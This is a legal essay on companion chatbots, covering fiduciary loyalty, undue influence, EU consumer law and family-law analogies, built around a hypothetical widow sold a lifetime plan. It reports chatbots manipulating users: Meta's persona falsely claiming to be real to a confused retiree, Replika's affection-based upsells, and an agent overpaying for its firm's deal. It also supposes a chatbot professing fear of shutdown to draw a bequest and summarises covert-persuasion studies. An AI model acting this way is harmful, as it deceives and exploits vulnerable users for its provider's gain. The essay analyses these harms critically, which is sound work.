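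In *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), Jacob Erickson of Vassar College argues that companies take on fiduciary responsibilities when they design conversational agents to seem human and act as advisers. Under the approach he calls fiduciary design, a chatbot asked about small-business loans would have to disclose that payday lenders had funded its platform, perhaps in a notice at the top of the message. If a conflict of interest were serious enough, the chatbot might decline to answer. It would also ask about privacy preferences at the start of a conversation, and could try to be engaging only where that did not conflict with the user's interests.

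Erickson argues that the companies behind the chatbot can owe the duty of loyalty, in reply to critics who say that nobody expects loyalty from a tool such as a hammer.

His reliance on disclosure suits the borrower better than it suits Ana. The borrower can go to another lender once he knows about the funding, but Ana's alternative is to give up the companion. She could learn that her provider makes money when she stays and still find it hard to say goodbye. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford brief on AI agents, that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and a reasonable alternative if they dislike what they learn.

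### Advertising and upgrades inside a conversation

*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) recounts what happened when the researcher Claire Boine downloaded Replika and set it to friendship mode. Within three minutes, after sixteen messages, it wrote, "I miss you… Can I send you a selfie of me right now?" The app then showed her a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly. The paper also mentions a press report about a married man whose wife found out that he had paid an app $10,000 for extras connected with a virtual girlfriend.

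A provider that owed users only a duty of care could defend the blurred selfie on the ground that it probably injured nobody. That defence would fail if the provider also owed a duty of loyalty, because it used a show of affection to sell something to a person who had asked for a friend. The $10,000 is harder to judge without knowing how the app obtained it. A duty of loyalty would require the company to show that it had not used the husband's attachment to get the money, but it would not limit how much adults may spend on their pleasures.

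Advertising for other companies' products is a further problem because users may not realise they are being sold something. Mauricio Figueroa, a law lecturer at Durham University, imagines a companion that responds to a user's insecurity with sympathy and then recommends a beauty product in the same tone. When he wrote, companion apps had not fully built advertising into their conversations, although OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Companies have a motive to go further, since Character.AI already depended heavily on advertising and a companion's records can show when its user is feeling low.

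*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a simpler example of the same conflict. A user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because its company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user still paid less than her limit and may never learn about the cheaper offer, which is why a breach does not depend on her complaining of a loss.

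Figueroa would deal with advertising in companion chats without fiduciary law, by clearly separating commercial from non-commercial conversation and banning undisclosed promotion in intimate exchanges. European consumer law already supports part of this. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, hiding the commercial purpose of a message is misleading if it is likely to change what the consumer decides, even if every statement in the message is true.

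A rule that advertisements must be labelled and kept out of the conversation is easier to enforce than a duty of loyalty, because a regulator can check compliance without working out what is best for each user. It is less effective when users are persuaded even though the commercial purpose is obvious.

### Ana's lifetime plan

Ana knew that she was buying something, what it cost, and that the company would receive the money, so a rule against disguised advertising would probably not help her.

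A duty of loyalty might help Ana. When she said goodbye, the company's product claimed to be lonely and then urged her to buy a plan from the company. In Marks's terms, that looks like both self-dealing and exploitation of emotional reliance. To keep the money, the company would have to show that Ana had given informed consent. She would have needed to know, at least, that the company could replace the model whenever it liked, and that if it did so within fifteen months, she would have been better off paying monthly. Under Lange's duty of candour, the phrase "never lose each other" is itself a breach, because it expresses a commitment the company was not prepared to keep.

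A loyal provider could still sell lifetime plans by describing them on an ordinary payment page, in the company's own voice, with a plain warning that the companion's persona might change. Some users, perhaps including Ana, would buy one on those terms. That would not excuse the sale the provider actually made to her, because a fiduciary cannot keep a profit by arguing that it would have earned the same money honestly.

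She would probably recover the $300, perhaps with a deduction for the six months she enjoyed, and would not have to prove serious emotional harm. The company would keep the monthly fees she paid before the sale, since she had agreed to them in advance. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the company was her fiduciary, a question that *Hopcraft* makes difficult.

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

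*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the Columbia law professor David Pozen, is the best-known attack on the idea of information fiduciaries. Their main example was Facebook, whose directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. What is good for users is often bad for shareholders, so a director who had to be loyal to both would be in an impossible position, and Khan and Pozen expected the users to lose.

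Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that this misunderstands company law, because directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law required the company to be loyal to its users, directors would have to see that it complied, and a director who knowingly ignored the duty could be personally liable, even if ignoring it was profitable. Banks and asset managers already owe fiduciary duties to clients while their directors answer to shareholders, and Tuch finds no sign that courts see this as a contradiction.

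Tuch is right about the law, but his reply does not refute Khan and Pozen's economic argument. In a blog post introducing their article, they observed that Facebook's only paying customers were advertisers, so it had little reason to put users first. A legal duty that conflicts with a company's entire source of income is likely to produce grudging compliance and much litigation.

Companion apps that charge subscriptions are in a somewhat better position, because the paying customer is Ana rather than an advertiser, and she can leave if she is unhappy. But the company still has a conflict of interest, because it earns more if she finds it painful to leave.

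Khan and Pozen also feared that a fiduciary label would make people complacent about the power of large platforms and distract them from stronger reforms. Lange responds by limiting his theory to extended use of AI assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. This answers the objection in principle, but legislators may not have the patience to pursue both.

### What Ana has put in the company's hands

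Like a trustee, an AI agent with a stored credit card can spend someone else's money. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the developers and deployers of these agents to owe loyalty within the task that the user delegates. One of their examples is Amazon's "Buy for Me", which can buy goods from other websites but gives Amazon an incentive to favour its commercial partners. The user has delegated a decision here, and disloyalty in making that decision is easy to describe.

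Ana has delegated nothing like that to her companion, which cannot sell her house or choose her doctor. If fiduciary law requires meaningful delegation, as Marks says, companions are a harder case than the advisers and agents he groups them with.

Balkin's theory gives a partial answer because it treats personal information as something valuable that a person can entrust to another, and Ana has entrusted hers to the company. Lange argues more broadly that the company has continuing control over matters central to her welfare, including her time, attention and mental health. He admits that an employer has similar control over its employees without being their fiduciary, so his argument also requires the undertaking.

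Doctors may be a better comparison than trustees. A patient makes her own decisions, but she relies on her doctor's judgement in making them, and the law protects that reliance. Ana's companion is in a comparable position whenever she asks it for advice. If she had asked whether the lifetime plan was worth the money, the company's product would have been advising her on the company's own sale. The case for loyalty would then be much stronger than when they are only chatting about her day.

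The fiduciary argument is therefore strongest for the advice a companion gives and the confidences users share with it. It applies less to how warm or funny a companion should be, because the company decides that more by taste than by judgement on the user's behalf.

### What a companion is for

We can usually tell whether a lawyer has been disloyal because it is clear what the client hired him to do. A companion chatbot's purpose is much less definite. If its purpose is to relieve a user's loneliness, a loyal companion might encourage her to ring an old friend, and it would be a success if she eventually cancelled her subscription. If its purpose is to be good company, her spending two hours a day with it may simply mean that she likes it. Other users want a romance, or somewhere to practise difficult conversations.

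A provider with an open-ended duty to serve Ana's best interests might also start deciding what those interests are. Erickson acknowledges this danger and wants the chatbot to be a trusted adviser, not a moral authority, one that could warn a user about vaping and still answer her question. He concedes that it is hard to say which harms the chatbot should refuse to assist with, and that ideas about a person's best interests differ between cultures. Lange would make a company justify any change to a chatbot that rests mainly on the company's own view of what is good for users, even if that view is correct.

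Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog offer a way to avoid most of this difficulty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). In a passage that Solove quotes, they describe loyalty as primarily a prohibition on designing tools and using data against the interests of people who trust a company, and only to the extent that those people have exposed themselves to the company. We don't need a complete theory of friendship to know that a friend should not use a widow's grief to sell her a subscription. A duty limited to such cases would cover Ana's $300 while leaving her free to spend her evenings as she likes. It would also be narrow enough for a legislature to enact as an ordinary prohibition, without calling the company a fiduciary.

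## Undue influence

Ana might get her $300 back without proving that the company was her fiduciary. English and American courts can undo a gift, will or contract obtained through undue influence, which is pressure or an abuse of trust that overrides a person's free judgment. Judges developed the doctrine largely for people who had given too much to someone they trusted, and they have never limited it to a fixed list of relationships.

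### From trust to a presumption

The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which mostly concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, explained that a court looks at how a person came to agree to a transaction. Sometimes the other party used open pressure, such as unlawful threats. In other cases, that party gained influence through a relationship and took unfair advantage of it, perhaps without any visible act of persuasion.

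Lawyers speak of actual undue influence when the claimant proves improper pressure directly, and of presumed undue influence when she asks the court to infer it. For the inference, she normally has to prove two things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that party had gained ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for explanation, because the relationship does not readily account for it.

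The burden then shifts to the other party to produce evidence that she decided freely. Evidence of independent advice can help, but it isn't conclusive.

The law presumes that parents, guardians, trustees, solicitors and doctors have influence over the people in their charge, so claimants in those relationships do not need to prove trust. All other claimants must show a confidential relationship, in which one side in fact trusts and relies on the other. This includes husbands and wives, because it is not unusual for a wife to give her husband money out of affection.

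The second requirement keeps the doctrine from applying to everyday transactions. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. He took his test from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), where Lord Justice Lindley asked whether a gift was too large to explain by "friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives on which ordinary men act".

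Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871 and gave it almost everything she owned. She left in 1879 and later sued to recover her money. The Spectator, reporting on the first hearing, said she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer. The Court of Appeal still presumed undue influence, because she had vowed obedience to the head of the sisterhood and its rules forbade her to consult outsiders without permission. But she lost, because most of the judges thought she had waited too long after leaving to sue.

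Miss Allcard fully understood what a sisterhood was and what she was giving it. Lord Nicholls accepted that someone can fully understand a gift and still make it under another's influence. So Ana's claim doesn't fail just because she knows her companion is software.

The usual remedy is to set the transaction aside, so that each side returns what it received. A court does not normally add compensation for distress. The claimant need not prove that she made a bad bargain.

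### Pressure without a relationship

In California, a claimant can establish undue influence without a confidential relationship, as the Court of Appeal's decision in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) shows. Police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity. According to his complaint, he had just been questioned and booked and had not slept for 40 hours when the school superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They said that they wanted to help him, that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once. He signed the resignation. The criminal charges were dismissed the next month, but the district refused to take him back.

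The court found no confidential relationship, since employers and employees negotiating a departure can be expected to look after themselves. It let the undue influence claim go ahead because Odorizzi had described both his own unusual susceptibility and excessive pressure from his employer. The court described undue influence as persuasion "which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". A very weak person may need protection even from ordinary pressure, while a normal person may need it when the pressure is extraordinary. The court ruled only on the complaint and did not decide whether Odorizzi's account was true.

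The opinion lists seven signs of over-persuasion and treats pressure as excessive when several appear together.

| Sign | Odorizzi's resignation | Ana's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | After 40 hours without sleep | As she was saying goodbye |
| Unusual place | His apartment | Her usual conversation with the companion |
| Demand to finish at once | Yes | It urged her to buy but set no deadline |
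| Stress on the consequences of delay | Dismissal and publicity | Losing each other |
| Several persuaders | Superintendent and principal | One companion |
| No adviser on the weaker side | He had none | She had none |
| Claim that there is no time for advice | Yes | No |

Ana can point to perhaps three of the seven. The company would quote the court's warning that a woman who buys a dress on impulse cannot return it just because the saleswoman "used all her wiles". Ana's lawyers would prefer *Moore v. Moore*, an older case discussed in the same opinion. Four relatives of a pregnant widow's late husband persuaded her to sign over her share of his estate a day or two after she had buried him. The judges could see no reason for the haste except that she was more likely to agree while in shock. Much would therefore depend on how recently Ana's husband had died and whether the company's system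 used what she had said about him.

### Ana and California's four factors

California later wrote a definition of undue influence into its Welfare and Institutions Code. Section 15610.70, which appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, describes it as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". A court must consider four factors:

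- The victim's vulnerability, which may come from isolation, emotional distress or dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known of it.
- The influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, carer, expert or spiritual adviser.
- The influencer's tactics, including haste, secrecy and "use of affection".
- The fairness of the result, including what the victim received for her money. An unfair result is not enough by itself.

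The definition is part of a law against the abuse of dependent adults and people aged 65 or over. Ana is 58, so she would have to rely on California's general contract law, under which *Odorizzi* was decided. The factors are still useful for testing her claim.

The widow's case is strong on tactics, because the sales pitch relied entirely on affection. It is also fairly strong on vulnerability, since a company that stores two hours of her conversation a day should know that she is widowed and lonely. Apparent authority is harder to show, unless she had been asking the companion for advice. Her case is weakest on fairness, because $300 for lifetime access looked like good value when she was paying $20 a month. It became a bad deal when the company later replaced the model, but that doesn't show that she was unduly influenced when she bought it.

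The presumption will probably not help her either. A court might accept that she trusted the companion, but a woman who talks to it for two hours a day has an obvious reason to buy a lifetime plan. She would therefore have to prove actual pressure on the evening of the sale. An English court would probably reject her claim, and her chances in California are only somewhat better. They would improve considerably if the company's records showed that it timed such offers for moments when users sounded sad.

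Ana should also complain promptly. The court counted Miss Allcard's delay from the day she left the sisterhood. Ana could argue that the influence over her ended when the persona disappeared.

### A house left to the company

Suppose a retired man's companion chatbot has told him for a year that it is afraid of being switched off. He cannot leave his house to the chatbot, because software cannot own property, so he leaves it to the provider. His relatives challenge the will.

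The gift is large enough to need explaining, but courts demand strong evidence before they overturn a will. The *50 State Undue Influence Project* quotes the California Supreme Court as requiring pressure "brought to bear directly on the testamentary act" that in effect amounted to coercion. A year of affectionate conversation does not meet that test, so the relatives need evidence that connects the companion to the making of the will.

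California courts can presume undue influence if a beneficiary had a confidential relationship with the dead person, took an active part in preparing the will and benefits unduly from it. A chatbot that proposed the gift, drafted the clause and explained where to sign would have taken a very active part, and the chat records would prove it. If it had only said that it was afraid, the relatives would have a much weaker case. They could also use the four factors in the definition of undue influence, because *Cal. Prob. Code § 86* (2013) extends that definition to probate cases alongside the existing case law.

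English courts have traditionally refused to presume undue influence in the making of a will, but the presumption applies to lifetime gifts. The man's family would have a better chance if he had given the house away while he was alive.

A legislature could avoid these arguments with a flat rule. An earlier California statute, which the Supreme Court of California interpreted, listed seven categories of people who could not validly receive such gifts, including the care custodian of a dependent adult. A similar rule for companion providers would spare families a dispute about a dead man's state of mind, but it would also invalidate a gift from a man who had no close relatives and knew exactly what he wanted.

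### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

A Meta chatbot influenced Thongbue Wongbandue, but he gave the company no money. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, reconstructs his last days from family interviews and chat transcripts. Wongbandue was a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had worked as a chef until a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He talked on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta.

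He told the chatbot that he had suffered a stroke and was confused. It said that its feelings for him went beyond sisterly love and proposed a meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a New York address and a door code. His wife and daughter tried to stop him, but on March 25, 2025, he hurried off to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

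Unlike Ana, he seems to have believed that a woman was waiting for him. A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, near the blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

His case is far stronger than Ana's on California's four factors. He was plainly vulnerable and had said so, the chatbot used affection, and the result was terrible. The definition covers persuasion that causes someone "to act or refrain from acting", which is wide enough to include a journey. But a court that finds undue influence sets aside a transaction, and his case involved no transaction. If he had paid Meta $500 to meet Billie, his family could have used the doctrine to ask for the money back, but not to seek compensation for his death.

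His relatives would need a claim for physical injury, such as negligence or product liability. The reasoning in *Garcia* would help them, since inviting a confused man to a stranger's apartment creates an obvious risk. Meta could answer that the risk was of his getting lost or robbed, and that anyone could trip on the way to a train. Some legal systems treat domination as a wrong even without a transaction, most clearly as coercive control in family law, but his whole exchange with Billie was only about a thousand words long.

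Horwitz also reported that Meta's internal standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing meetings. After he asked about the standards, Meta removed passages that permitted romantic role-play with children, but it had not changed the provisions for adults. It declined to comment on the death. Four months after the death, Billie was still suggesting dates, and invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

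### The companion, the company and intent

Ana's provider could argue that she trusted her companion and had no particular feelings about the company. An English court faced a similar problem in *Lyon v Home* (1868). Jane Lyon, an elderly widow, gave a fortune to the medium Daniel Home after séances in which her dead husband seemed to tell her to. She was attached to her husband, but Home delivered the messages and received the money. The court made him justify the gifts and, when he could not, ordered him to return them. Ana's provider likewise controls what her companion says and receives the payment.

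Blaming the chatbot as a third party would not help a provider either, because a chatbot is not a person. Traditionally, a contract stands if the other side did not know that a third party had procured it improperly, though House of Lords decisions require banks to take precautions when a wife guarantees her husband's debts. These rules could matter on platforms where users create characters for one another. If a stranger's character persuaded someone to buy the platform's premium plan, a court might have to consider what the platform knew.

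Whether undue influence must be intentional is less settled. In a 2002 judgment, Sir Martin Nourse quoted a statement from *Allcard* that the court intervenes "not on the ground that any wrongful act has in fact been committed". Lord Nicholls, however, wrote that undue influence means someone has misused their influence. The two views are compatible if keeping an unfair benefit can be a misuse, whether or not anyone planned to get it.

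California's Civil Code is more explicit. Its 1872 definition, partly reproduced in *Undoing Undue Influence* (Nerenberg, 2021), begins with people who use another's confidence in them for the purpose of obtaining an unfair advantage. It would be strange to look for that purpose in a language model. If employees tested several goodbye messages and kept the one that sold the most plans, the company's purpose is clear enough. If the model produced the message unprompted and nobody noticed, Ana would have to rely on other parts of the definition, which cover taking unfair advantage of someone's weakness of mind or distress.

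### What the persuasion experiments show

A claimant who cannot use the presumption has to prove that the influence affected her. The results of experiments on AI persuasion differ greatly depending on whether the chatbot argues openly.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own general-purpose assistant and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation allowed it naturally. Other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

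When the researchers treated support for the policy as a yes-or-no vote, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, and one open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although a finer scale detected a small shift. The covert assistant raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in that group never encountered it. The opinions of those who did moved little more. Users also rated the covert assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

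Ana's companion had no such shortage of opportunities, because it could try to persuade her at every goodbye, and it did so openly. Her experience was closer to the single conversation. But these participants had known their assistant for only a few weeks, and the researchers measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports a study in which people talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. That would be little comfort to Ana, because the influence would need to last only a minute or so for her to buy a lifetime plan.

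In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage mainly to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, whether or not they were accurate. When they limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than coached champion debaters. Ana's companion made no factual case, so these results do not show that an appeal to loneliness would be as effective at selling.

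Evidence conflicts on whether people are more easily persuaded by chatbots they feel close to. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people who felt one point closer to a charity's chatbot gave about €1 more. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who had more trust in a chatbot's competence tended to be persuaded more, while those who had more emotional trust in it tended to be persuaded less. Both findings are correlations, and neither study involved a companion chatbot that someone had used for months.

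People can also trust a chatbot's advice without changing their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize with a charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT and others with another participant. They rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing, but average donations did not differ significantly between these two groups and a third that received no advice. Nobody had told ChatGPT to push for a particular answer, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. Judges therefore have good reason to require more than trust before presuming undue influence.

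### Where persuasion ends

Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher, describes persuasion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), makes a similar distinction but defines manipulation more broadly, as bypassing or weakening someone's ability to reason. By that standard Ana has a fair complaint. Her companion made it feel unkind to refuse the plan, whereas an ordinary advertisement would have tried to make the plan attractive. That feeling gave her no information about whether the plan was worth $300.

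Objecting to a chatbot's tactics does not prove that they worked. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in three countries and found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, but a court applying undue influence must find that the influence caused the transaction. A transcript full of emotional pleas would not be enough if Ana had already decided to buy.

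No formula will separate a saleswoman's tactics from a companion's pleas in every case. But the saleswoman has only twenty minutes with a stranger, while Ana had confided in her companion for months. That history is a sound reason to allow a provider less pressure than a saleswoman, even if the same words would be harmless from someone else.

### Small payments and European consumer law

Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $300, let alone a single $20 monthly payment. Small payments also weaken the legal claim, because none of them calls for explanation. A user who spends $10,000 in small amounts over two years could ask a court to consider the total, but she would still need to show how she came to make the payments. Users would find it difficult to sue as a group, since undue influence depends on each person's circumstances. Partly for these reasons, some legislators prefer to prohibit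 particular sales tactics.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also uses the term "undue influence", but applies it to practices that a regulator can stop across a whole market. A business exerts undue influence when it exploits a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. As with hidden advertising, the practice is unlawful if it is likely to change the average consumer's decision about a transaction or, when it is aimed at an especially vulnerable group, the decision of an average member of that group. Authorities therefore do not have to prove that the practice affected Ana's own decision.

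The directive requires courts to consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, and whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement could qualify. The directive covers decisions to keep or end a contract as well as decisions to buy, so it can apply to monthly renewals and pleas not to cancel. Consumers harmed by an unfair practice can seek compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract.

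Pressure must do more than make the customer feel awkward. In a 2019 case about the telephone company Orange Polska, the EU's Court of Justice held that asking customers to sign a contract while a courier waited was not automatically aggressive. It could become aggressive if the courier added pressure, for instance by warning that delay would mean worse terms. A companion chatbot that says it will be lonely applies a different kind of pressure, and a court would have to decide whether the provider's influence over the user's feelings is a position of power.

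The directive would not have covered Wongbandue's walk to the station, because it was not a decision about a transaction. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is closer to his case. Article 5 bans certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability, even if nobody intended the system to distort behaviour. But as Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A death would meet that condition, but the loss of $300 probably would not.

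## Lessons from family law

Thongbue Wongbandue's family could not claim undue influence, because he had made no gift, will or contract. Family courts are used to examining a whole relationship, including harm that involves no money. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, the manuscript of a 2025 Minnesota Law Review article, Clare Huntington of Columbia Law School argues that lawmakers should draw on this experience when regulating companion chatbots.

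Huntington calls the tie between a user and a companion chatbot a relationship because the user experiences it as one. She accepts that the chatbot feels nothing and that the user has only an illusion of being loved. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, she describes creating a companion called Edith. While riding the subway, she told it about an annoyance at work, texted with it for about 35 minutes, and got off the train feeling better.

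### Why states regulate relationships

Huntington points out that the state is already heavily involved in close relationships, although many people think it should stay out of them. Legislatures set a minimum age for marriage and require parents to send their children to school, and courts issue orders against violent partners. She traces the state's interest to research on attachment, the drive to form close emotional bonds and rely on them for security.

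In experiments published in 1959, the psychologist Harry Harlow raised baby rhesus monkeys with two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Some monkeys got milk from the wire mother and others from the cloth one, but both groups clung to the cloth mother for about 15 hours a day and turned to it when stressed. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory, which holds that children seek closeness to a carer, protest when separated and return to the carer when in danger. Adults behave similarly towards partners, relatives and close friends.

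Harlow's monkeys became attached to an object that could not care for them, which invites comparison with chatbots. They grew into lazy adolescents and later abusive parents, so a strong attachment can do little good for whoever forms it. But the monkeys had never had a real mother, whereas Ana has had human company all her life, so their outcomes are a poor basis for predicting hers.

According to Huntington, the state has an interest in encouraging good attachments because they tend to produce healthy people who can hold jobs and take part in self-government. The state supports these attachments by giving spouses and parents legal status, offering tax credits and limiting outsiders' power to interfere in their relationships. It also has an interest in preventing abuse and neglect. One estimate she cites put the lifetime cost of violence between partners in the United States at $3.6 trillion,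 of which the government pays 37%.

Huntington argues that both interests extend to companion chatbots. The state has a reason to encourage companions if they relieve loneliness and to step in if they drive people away from one another. An insult from a companion can also hurt more than one from a stranger, because the user is attached to the companion.

The state's interest in preventing harm applies more easily to companion chatbots than its interest in encouraging attachment. States favour marriage and parenthood partly because spouses and parents look after people who would otherwise need public help. A companion chatbot can keep a user company when she has flu, but it cannot provide physical care, such as bringing her food.

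Huntington offers principles for legislators, regulators and judges working in areas of law other than family law. She does not propose that users be able to bring family-law claims over what a companion does. In a product liability case, for instance, attachment research would help a claimant show that the company could have predicted her dependence on the companion.

### Power, age and the freedom to leave

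Much of what Huntington borrows from family law concerns unequal power. Parents inevitably have power over small children, so the law limits how they may use it. When a couple divorces, a judge can award compensation to the spouse who gave up earnings to raise the children. The legal scholar Frances Olsen argued that a state also makes a political choice when it stays out of family life, because it leaves the stronger person in control. Huntington applies this argument to companion chatbots, since without regulation the company decides how the companion behaves and how much it encourages the user to return.

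Huntington also takes from family law the practice of protecting minors more than adults. An adult whose partner abuses her can usually decide whether to seek a civil protection order and when to end it, but the legal standard for removing a child from a parent does not include the child's wishes. For adult users, Huntington therefore suggests light measures against dependence, such as a warning label, or a message about sources of help when someone mentions self-harm. For minors, she would consider age limits and designs that make the chatbot seem less human. She adds, as a tactical point, that voters accept rules protecting children more readily than rules for adults.

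Under a framework that Huntington developed with the legal scholar Elizabeth Scott, any rule for minors should start from evidence about their wellbeing. Lawmakers should also explain the rule's wider social benefits and consider racial and class inequality. The framework does not always favour restriction, since companions may help children learn to read or practise a language. Where research gives no clear answer, Huntington would leave parents considerable discretion. Parents would currently have a great deal to decide, because some of the best trials on dependence, including the one by Kirk and colleagues, recruited only adults.

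Huntington's light measures for adults do not fit the problem she identifies very well. In *The Law of Attachment*, a Columbia University manuscript, she criticises disclosure rules for focusing on people who mistake a chatbot for a human, when the bigger danger is that people become attached even when they know it is a chatbot. A warning label has much the same weakness. She describes a 28-year-old woman, known as Ayrin, who fell in love with a companion she had made with ChatGPT while living in a different country from her husband. Ayrin paid $200 a month to escape the limits on her use and hid the charges from him because they could not afford them. A label would probably not have told Ayrin anything she didn't know.

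*The Law of Attachment* also lists questions for regulators, starting with whether the design lets users detach. A rule based on that question would suit Ana better than a label. It could bar her provider from answering a goodbye with a plea to stay or a sales offer, but still let her talk to the companion for as long as she liked. The lesson about power supports such a rule. Ana being an adult is no objection to it, because making it easier for her to leave hardly restricts her autonomy.

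### Coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour through which one person dominates another, often without violence. An abuser might cut his partner off from her friends, control her money and monitor where she goes. Each act may look minor on its own. The sociologist Evan Stark described such behaviour as taking away the victim's liberty and sense of self, according to a summary of his work in *Coercive Control Codification* (2021), a guide from BWJP, an American resource centre on domestic violence.

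In a 2023 California case, a judge gave a mother full custody of her child and a permanent restraining order against her former husband, who had written hundreds of pages of rules for her. It was one of the first American cases to find domestic violence on the basis of coercive control alone, according to The Marshall Project's *How 'Coercive Control' Is Expanding Domestic Abuse Laws in Several States* (2025).

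Some companions behave similarly. Huntington discusses a "possessive boyfriend" character that a third party created on Character.AI. Such characters express intense jealousy, keep asking where the user is and try to limit her contact with other people. The National Domestic Violence Hotline lists all three behaviours as warning signs. Huntington fears that these characters could train users to accept abusive partners, but says they might also help users recognise abuse safely, and calls for research.

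California defines coercive control as conduct that unreasonably interferes with a person's free will and liberty "in purpose or effect" (Child Welfare Information Gateway, *Definitions of Domestic Violence*, 2026). A victim therefore need not prove that anyone intended the interference, and the abuser may act through an internet-connected device. But the law covers only abuse by a spouse, a partner, a relative or someone in a similar position, so a user could not obtain an order under it against a chatbot provider. Massachusetts accepts a reduced sense of physical safety or autonomy as sufficient harm (Child Welfare Information Gateway, 2026). New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1522-FN* (2026) is narrower because it requires the victim to reasonably fear for her physical safety, and few messages from a companion chatbot would cause that fear.

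Most states do not regulate emotional abuse between partners. Huntington cites a 2009 study that found about a third of states recognised it as a legal wrong. Laws that name coercive control have spread since 2020. In June 2024, Massachusetts became the seventh state to pass one, according to Ms. Magazine's *Massachusetts Gov. Maura Healey Signs Coercive Control Bill Into Law* (2024). Most states had no such law in May 2026, according to *Coercive control*, a page from Plain to See, a company that sells software for analysing messages in these cases. Nearly all the new state laws apply in civil or family courts, but Hawaii made coercive control a minor crime in 2021, under a pilot programme planned to last five years.

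Part of the reluctance comes from people who work with victims. As The Marshall Project reports, taking money or reading a partner's messages can be a form of control, but a victim planning her escape may do the same things. In one recent case, a woman asked for a protection order, her partner accused her of coercive control in return, and the judge dismissed both requests. These objections are much weaker when the law regulates a company.

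| Reason for restraint between partners | Does it apply to a chatbot provider? |
|---|---|
| Emotional abuse is hard to define | Yes, and role-play makes it harder |
| A broad rule may restrict protected speech | Yes |
| Police and courts may target poor families and families of colour | Much less, because the company has to comply |
| Abusers may turn the law against their victims | Hardly, since a company cannot plausibly claim that a user dominates it |
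| Abuse happens in private and leaves little evidence | Much less, because companies appear to record conversations |

Definition is a serious problem because a user may have asked for a jealous character and may be enjoying the story. In her interview, Huntington says that family law is very cautious about the emotional side of adult relationships except in extreme cases. She is more willing to restrict what a company offers to a 13-year-old. That seems right, since it is easier to regulate by a customer's age than by the tone of an argument.

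Ana's companion chatbot pleaded with her when she tried to leave, but she still saw whoever she wanted and spent her money as she chose. Calling that coercive control would stretch the term too far. The label would be more plausible if the chatbot had spent months turning her against her friends.

### Confidences and surveillance

Attachment encourages people to tell a companion things they would not tell a shop. Huntington cites a 2024 review of romantic chatbots that found almost all the companies sold users' data, shared it for advertising or disclosed too little about their practices. Privacy scholars had already warned about intimate data, and Huntington adds family law's long and often unhappy experience of officials watching people at home.

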